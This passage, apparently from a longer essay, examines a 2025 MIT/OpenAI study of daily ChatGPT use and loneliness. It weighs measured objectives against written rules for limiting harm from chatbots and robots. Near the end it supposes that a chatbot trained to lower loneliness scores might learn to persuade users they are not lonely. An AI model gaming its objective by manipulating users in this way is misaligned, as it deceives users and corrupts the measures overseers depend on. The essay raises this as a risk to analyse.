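*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is one of the more careful attempts to measure how conversational AI affects its users. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice. Questionnaires measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic (compulsive or excessive) use.

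People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the study lonelier and more dependent. They also socialised less and showed more problematic use. These differences remained after the researchers adjusted for starting scores. A designer might want to use this finding to limit daily minutes, much as engineers used pain thresholds to limit speed.

A chatbot can time a conversation as it happens, so it partly meets the condition that the cause be measurable. But minutes may be a poor proxy, since ten minutes about a recipe count the same as ten minutes about a bereavement.

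The study did not establish a relation between dose and injury. The researchers assigned the voice and the topic but not the minutes, so people who were becoming lonelier for other reasons may have talked to the chatbot more. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion paper, lists the team's preregistered questions, which concern voice and topic, not minutes. Participants also averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged 28, so the results can't support a limit for somebody who talks to a chatbot for four hours.

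Even the effect of the voice is hard to interpret. People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day and text for 4.4. Among people who spent the same time, voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but this comparison leaves out any harm the voice causes by keeping people talking longer.

The condition of an agreed outcome scale is not met either. Each questionnaire gives a score, but there is no agreed way to weigh a point of loneliness against a point of dependence. At equal minutes of use, people assigned personal topics scored 0.03 points worse on loneliness than people with a free choice, but 0.06 points better on dependence and 0.03 better on problematic use. A designer who weighted all points equally would therefore encourage personal conversations, while one who gave a point of loneliness more than three times the weight of a point on either of the other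 scales would discourage them. Researchers could collect something like disability weights for these states, but the study does not include any.

*Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who report both less loneliness and more problematic use. It also describes users of the companion chatbot Replika who felt intense loss when the company changed or ended the relationship. Cutting a user off can therefore cause harm, whereas stopping a robot arm is usually safe unless it has trapped someone.

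Later records are the weakest point. People with a broken leg go to a hospital, and police often come to a crash. Someone who has become slightly lonelier over a month may tell nobody, and no doctor could trace the change to a chatbot. The study's records end after four weeks. It also had no group without a chatbot, so it lacks the comparison that both definitions of harm require. Average loneliness fell slightly over the month, but Fang and colleagues warn that holidays or the season could explain this.

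Better experiments could solve part of this problem. Researchers could randomly assign daily time limits, include people who use no chatbot, and follow everyone for a year. Such a study might show how harm changes with daily use at moderate levels, but it would not provide the weights needed for an objective.

### For and against measured objectives

The best argument for a measured objective is that other people can show it to be wrong. The Fraunhofer team repeated the Mainz pain trials and found that many of the pressure limits were probably too high. Nobody could test a rule that a robot should avoid distress in the same way. Numbers also make it easier to see trade-offs that a designer may not have noticed. In Google's patent, for example, hitting a pedestrian counted as much as missing 2,000 turns.

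Richens and colleagues add a mathematical argument against using people's ratings of results to teach software to avoid harm. They consider objectives based only on what happened, not on what would have happened otherwise. They prove that, under mild assumptions, for any such objective, some change in conditions would lead the software to choose an action that is more harmful than an alternative but has no greater expected benefit. The proof does not show that such changes are common. Accounting for what would have happened otherwise requires a model of how actions cause outcomes, which engineers have for a gripper and a hand but nobody yet has for a chatbot and a user.

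The case against measured objectives is that they give zero weight to anything the designer leaves out. The aripiprazole model leaves out side effects, and an objective for a car that counts only MAIS3+ injuries leaves out the fright of a cyclist whom the car passes too closely. In the chatbot study, a designer who minimised dependence at equal minutes of use would choose the engaging voice, which people used for about 40% longer than text. That choice would score well on the objective but encourage heavier use, which was associated with worse scores on all four questionnaires.

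Defenders can answer that the designer should measure more. This works for side effects, which trials already record, but less well when the software can influence the measurement. Whether a bone breaks doesn't depend on what the robot's designers hoped for, whereas a chatbot trained to lower users' loneliness scores might learn to persuade them that they are not lonely.

For chatbots, it therefore seems better to use the questionnaires as a check than as an objective. A company could compare two versions in a randomised trial and withdraw the one that leaves people worse off, without training either version on the scores. Written rules could cover harms that nobody has measured, such as encouraging a user to drop their friends. A robot with a language model can combine the approaches more directly, using measured limits for force and speed, and written rules for situations like the child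 reaching for the coffee.
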